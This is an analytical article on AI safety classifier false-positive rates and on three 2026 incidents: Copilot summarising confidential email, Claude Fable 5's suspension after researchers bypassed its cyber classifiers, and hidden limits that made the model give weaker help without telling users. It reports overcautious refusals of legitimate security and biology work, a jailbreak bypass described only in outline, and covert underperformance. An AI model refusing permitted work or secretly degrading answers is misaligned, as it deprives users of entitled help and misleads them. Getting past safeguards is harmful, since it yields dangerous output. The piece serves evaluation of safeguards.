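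Both methods give a flag rate, but the developer has to keep flagged exchanges and read them to find the false alarms. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the company will retain all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. The policy deterred some customers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions.

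### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first published classifiers in 2025, which suggests the rate fell by a factor of almost eight.

Most of that fall doesn't come from the new design. The researchers also built their own version of the older system, with separate input and output classifiers, and it flagged far less than 0.38%:

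| System | Share of live traffic flagged |
|---|---|
| Older design, as reported in 2025 | 0.38% |
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 0.050% |

The rebuilt version of the older design flagged about a fifth as much traffic as the original. The production system reduced flags by only another third. It flagged more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade, but cost much less to run than either.

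Stricter limits on flagging probably explain much of the first drop. The rebuilt system was allowed to refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the original could add up to 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on its longer conversations. Reducing flags this way is an improvement only if recall does not also fall.

The 0.38% increase is also imprecise. It was measured over 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. It is a rate per conversation, whereas the 0.05% is a rate per query.

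All five systems screen only for help with weapons of mass destruction, a topic few people discuss with a chatbot. An operator who also wants to filter hacking, self-harm or hate speech should expect many more flags, even if the classifier is equally accurate.

### Why sessions and queries don't compare

Claude Fable 5 launched with much wider safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with that of the system that flagged 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries.

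If each query has an independent probability *q* of a flag, the probability of at least one flag in a session of *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A classifier that flags one query in 2,000 (*q* = 0.05%) could interrupt 1.0% of sessions with 20 queries and 4.9% of longer sessions with 100 queries, such as long coding sessions.

Flags aren't independent in practice, which makes it even harder to convert between session and query rates. In a sample of 100 sessions with 20 queries each, five sessions might contain a flag. If each of those five has a single flag, the classifier has flagged 5 of 2,000 queries, or 0.25%. If the five sessions belong to virologists and the classifier flags everything they ask, it has flagged 100 queries, or 5%. A conversation normally stays on the weaker model after a fallback, so the first flag may also prevent later ones from being counted.

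Fable 5's safeguards surely flagged a larger share of queries than the weapons classifiers did, since the safeguards covered many more subjects. The two published figures can't show how much larger that share was.

### Who gets the flags

An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. Outside organisations that tested Fable 5 in June 2026 faced the same safeguards as paying customers, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

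Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with the weaker Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%. Someone doing general office work might never have noticed the safeguards, while a scientist who hadn't set up a fallback could have lost about 40% of the correct answers.

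Security researchers complained within a day of Fable 5's launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. By contrast, Endor Labs, a software security company, saw no refusals when it gave the model 200 coding tasks relevant to security.

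Both accounts may be accurate. Anthropic meant to allow work like writing secure code, while studying attacks is much closer to what it meant to block. Complaints also come mostly from people who had trouble, so they show which kinds of work the safeguards disrupt but not how often. Endor Labs' result is better evidence about frequency, though only for its own kind of task. If the true refusal rate were 1%, a test of 200 tasks would still produce no refusals about 13% of the time.

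The disruption to coding grew when Anthropic restored Fable 5 after suspending it in June. Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, retested the model and found that it solved 54.8% of software engineering tasks, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Its scores on other professional work hardly changed.

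That is a big drop for a safeguard that hands tasks to another capable model. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3% of the same tasks, about 20 points below Fable 5's June score. If the flagged tasks were typical of the test, about half of the test's tasks would have had to switch to Opus 4.8 to lower the score by 10 points. The share could be smaller if the classifier mostly flagged tasks where Fable 5 had a larger lead, or if switching models partway through disrupted some of the work.

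### The biology revision

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology.

Dangerous and beneficial research can involve the same steps, so it is hard to draw a precise boundary between them. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as this kind of research.

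Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules from which it generates training examples, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still of little use to professional biologists.

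About 85% of the requests that used to fall back no longer did, which shows how imprecise the first classifier was. If the new classifier still caught everything Anthropic wanted to block, at least that share of the original fallbacks were false alarms.

But some of the 850 may have been correct flags that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and gives no miss rate from before or after the change. If 1% of the lost flags were correct, eight or nine requests that should have fallen back would now get through for every 1,000 that the old classifier stopped, and the headline figure would still be 85%. Anthropic could show whether the new classifier misses more by running both on the same set of harmful requests and publishing the recall of each.

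Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, later described the improvement differently, stating that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Biology fallbacks as a whole may have fallen by less. If 800 of 1,000 fallbacks had been for elementary questions and 200 for research, an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would have removed 680, or 68% of the total. The statement is consistent with an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks only if nearly all the original fallbacks were for elementary questions, or if fallbacks for research fell too.

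### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, accepting more friction for harmless users. It reported that the new cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. That figure doesn't show how many people the safeguards affect. It also doesn't show how much of the increase is false alarms, since "potentially harmful" includes dual-use work.

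The number of blocks depends on three things:

blocks = harmful requests × recall / precision

In OpenAI's labelled tests, which used deliberately hard cases, the new cybersecurity monitor had a recall of about 81%. Assuming the number of harmful requests stayed the same, a tenfold increase in blocks with unchanged precision would mean that the older safeguards caught only about 8% of those requests. If they had instead caught 40%, the new monitor would catch about twice as many harmful requests, and precision would have had to fall to about a fifth of its previous level to produce the same increase in blocks. The actual figures may lie between these cases, and OpenAI may also have widened its definition of what to block.

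OpenAI gave a similar warning before GPT-6 Astra's September release, writing that it expected the model's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". It gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow. The friction seems to have extended to biology, where Astra refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol in SecureBio's test.

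Live flag rates for Astra and Sol would be hard to compare because Astra refuses more requests on its own. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. An output classifier should let refusals through, so better refusal training can lower the classifier's flag rate even if users get no more of their questions answered.

### Later changes to Fable

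Anthropic says the new cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produce 60% fewer false positives than the previous ones, and that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted. Some blocks that were correct under the old rules would now count as false positives. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model.

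In Anthropic's own benchmark results, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes the footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". On those figures, the older safeguards reduced the model's score by about 8%. The newest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, seems to lose less. With its safeguards on, it scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The tests are different, so the smaller gap may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

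*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's early figures for Fable 5.2, released in November. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 across the company's main applications. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, the overall fall of 55% implies that cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1.

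Two successive cuts of 60% would leave cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their original level, if Anthropic measured both the same way. But that original level was unusually high if it includes blocks by the classifier added when Fable 5 returned. If the new safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, as Anthropic says, most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms.

The remaining restrictions affect specialists heavily. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Its verification programmes are meant to help these users but may not always be enough. After the release of Fable 5.1, paddo found a forum comment from someone who said they were in the cybersecurity programme and still couldn't use Fable for detection engineering (writing software rules that recognise attacks).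 This is one anonymous report, but the programme exists to support such defensive work.

### What live data hide

A harmful response that the classifier misses isn't flagged, so a developer would have to search the released responses to find it. Replaying past conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does, partly substitutes for that search. When OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

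That is accurate enough to be useful, but the replay doesn't include the outer checks, so it can't show how much the classifiers miss. It also leaves out conversations with images and users who opt out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models, which someone planning serious misuse has a good reason to do. Automatic grading is weakest where harm is rarest, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies, it would produce about 100 false reports in every 100,000 replies, more than ten times the 8.6 that OpenAI forecast for harassment.

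Developers also learn about false alarms from user reports, but users can report only what they notice. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that acted without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's apology, which explains that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause "very few false positives". Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to need broader ones that would flag more harmless requests. Still, users who see a false alarm can send feedback, click a thumbs-down button or file an appeal, while users who get a worse answer because of a hidden safeguard would probably blame the model.

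Many users who see a false alarm won't appeal, and some will leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

A classifier can look better when the users it wrongly flags leave. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten queries a day, and 20 of them are toxicologists whose every query the classifier flags. The flag rate is 2%. If 15 of the toxicologists switch to another company's model, the flag rate falls to about 0.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed and the five who stayed still can't get an answer.

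## Three incidents in 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails that companies had set it to ignore. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers could be bypassed. Days earlier, users had learned that the same model secretly gave weaker help with some AI development. Copilot failed to enforce a rule that nobody disputed, whereas the arguments over Fable 5 were about which requests it should block and whether Anthropic had to tell users when the model limited its help.

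### Copilot and the confidential emails

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test of a data loss prevention rule for Confidential items, run after Microsoft fixed the code error. The writer sent a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

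Before the fix, the rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. On 3 February, Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324, blaming a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items there despite their labels. The fault doesn't seem to have affected other folders. Since the labels were correct, a better sensitivity classifier would not have prevented the failure.

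The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* cites a log of alerts showing that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault. This was 13 days after the first customer reports, and Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", so an administrator could easily have missed that a security rule had failed. The alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

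Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that users had written the affected emails themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm, since a manager who gets a summary of their own email about a pay dispute learns nothing new, though they might paste the summary into a message to somebody else. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) suggests that Copilot could also read other people's emails quoted in the same threads, but the user would normally have received those too. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had spread further within organisations or outside them.

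An average error rate could easily have hidden this fault. Suppose a company has 10,000 labelled items, 400 of them in the two affected folders, and Copilot can read all 400. The rule then fails for 4% of items overall, but for every item in those folders. An auditor who checked 50 items at random would have about a 13% chance of picking none of the 400 and missing the fault. One labelled test email in each folder would reveal it. Office 365 for IT Pros similarly criticises Microsoft's own testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

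Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how long the fault lasted. According to The Stack, 21 January could be the date of the first reports or of an update that broke the rule. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted in the article, argues that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". A company can't inspect that code, but it can repeat the Project Bunny test regularly in every folder.

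### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a large safety margin in its cybersecurity classifiers. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

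The report reached the White House within days of the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

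At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government treated the bypass as a serious security risk. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises an account posted on X by David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'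 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities that set the model apart.

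More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), they denied that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage, arguing that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They also said its safeguards were so aggressive that security specialists had joked about them on launch day. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government imposed no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it.

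These objections are strong if the flaws in Amazon's report were the most the technique could produce. Comparing models on those flaws shows that the reported answers gave an attacker little help, but not what the technique would have produced on harder targets. Politics also makes the government's motives hard to judge, because the government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

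Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was disputed.

Under Anthropic's cyber classes, published after the suspension, finding these flaws would be low-risk because other models could find them too. But Fable 5 should block exploit development, even when other models can write the same exploits. By that standard, the exploit demonstration looks like a false negative, though it may have been harmless. A test that counted only misses would give it the same weight as failing to block a new attack on a power grid.

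### The replacement classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

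The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different one. The security benefit may also be small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, an attacker could get much the same answer from it. Programmers also faced more false alarms.

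Still, the new classifier may have been worth building, because it helped bring the model back. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

For users, the suspension was far more disruptive than the classifiers' ordinary mistakes. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Even if every flag had been wrong and left the user with no answer, the safeguards would have taken about a year to disrupt as many sessions as the suspension did. A developer that sets its threshold by weighing false alarms against possible cyberattacks would leave out the risk of a suspension, which depends on who discovers a miss and how the government reacts, as well as on what an attacker could do with the answer.

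### Hidden limits on AI development

The argument over disclosure began within hours of Fable 5's release. Requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology were openly routed to a weaker model. Fable 5 still answered some requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure, but its answers were less capable and users were not notified. Anthropic disclosed this second practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

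Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the work of developers who would ignore its terms. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, was more concerned about power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for research while limiting what others could do with it.

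By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It explained the change the next day through its developer account, ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic had hidden the limits to keep them narrow and release the model quickly. A visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it by changing a request until the warning disappears. Anthropic therefore warned that there would be more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

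That reasoning is plausible, but secrecy probably offered less protection than it seems. The system card had already revealed that the limits existed, so a determined developer could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's and looked for unusually poor ones. Ordinary users were less likely to make that comparison, and they had no warning that an answer might be deliberately weak.

The estimate of 0.03% also understates the problem for the people affected. If developers doing this kind of work sent 0.3% of all traffic, the limits would affect one in ten of their requests. They would also have reason to doubt the other nine, because a poor answer could be an ordinary mistake or the result of a deliberate limit. Researchers comparing models would have the same difficulty. One user pointed out in reply to ClaudeDevs that visible fallbacks let testers separate answers by which model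 produced them.

Once the limits were visible, users could report mistaken flags, so an increase in reports could have come from errors that had previously gone unnoticed as well as from new ones. Anthropic later listed language-model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, so the increase in false positives it warned about may not have lasted.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change that made the limits visible but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

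### Why the remedies differ

Microsoft could fix Copilot with no obvious downside for other users, because everyone agreed that the labelled emails should have stayed out of its answers. Both of Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 involved trade-offs. Blocking the reported technique interrupted ordinary coding more often, and Anthropic expected more false alarms from making its limits on AI development visible.

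More testing would help most with a fault like Copilot's, where the correct response to a planted email is clear. It would have done less to resolve the dispute over Amazon's report, because the two sides disagreed about how much the result mattered. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have resolved the main objection to the hidden limits, which was that users did not know when it was acting.

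To address disputes over jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could find it. If it adds no ability, it scores zero regardless of the other factors. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero, even though the new classifier now blocks it.

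A shared scale could have made the argument in June more specific, but both sides would still have had to agree on which tools to compare Fable 5 with and whether a few software flaws were a fair test of what the technique could do. Anthropic also lets reviewers raise a score when they think the formula understates the danger, so officials who saw a potential cyber weapon could still have argued for a higher score.
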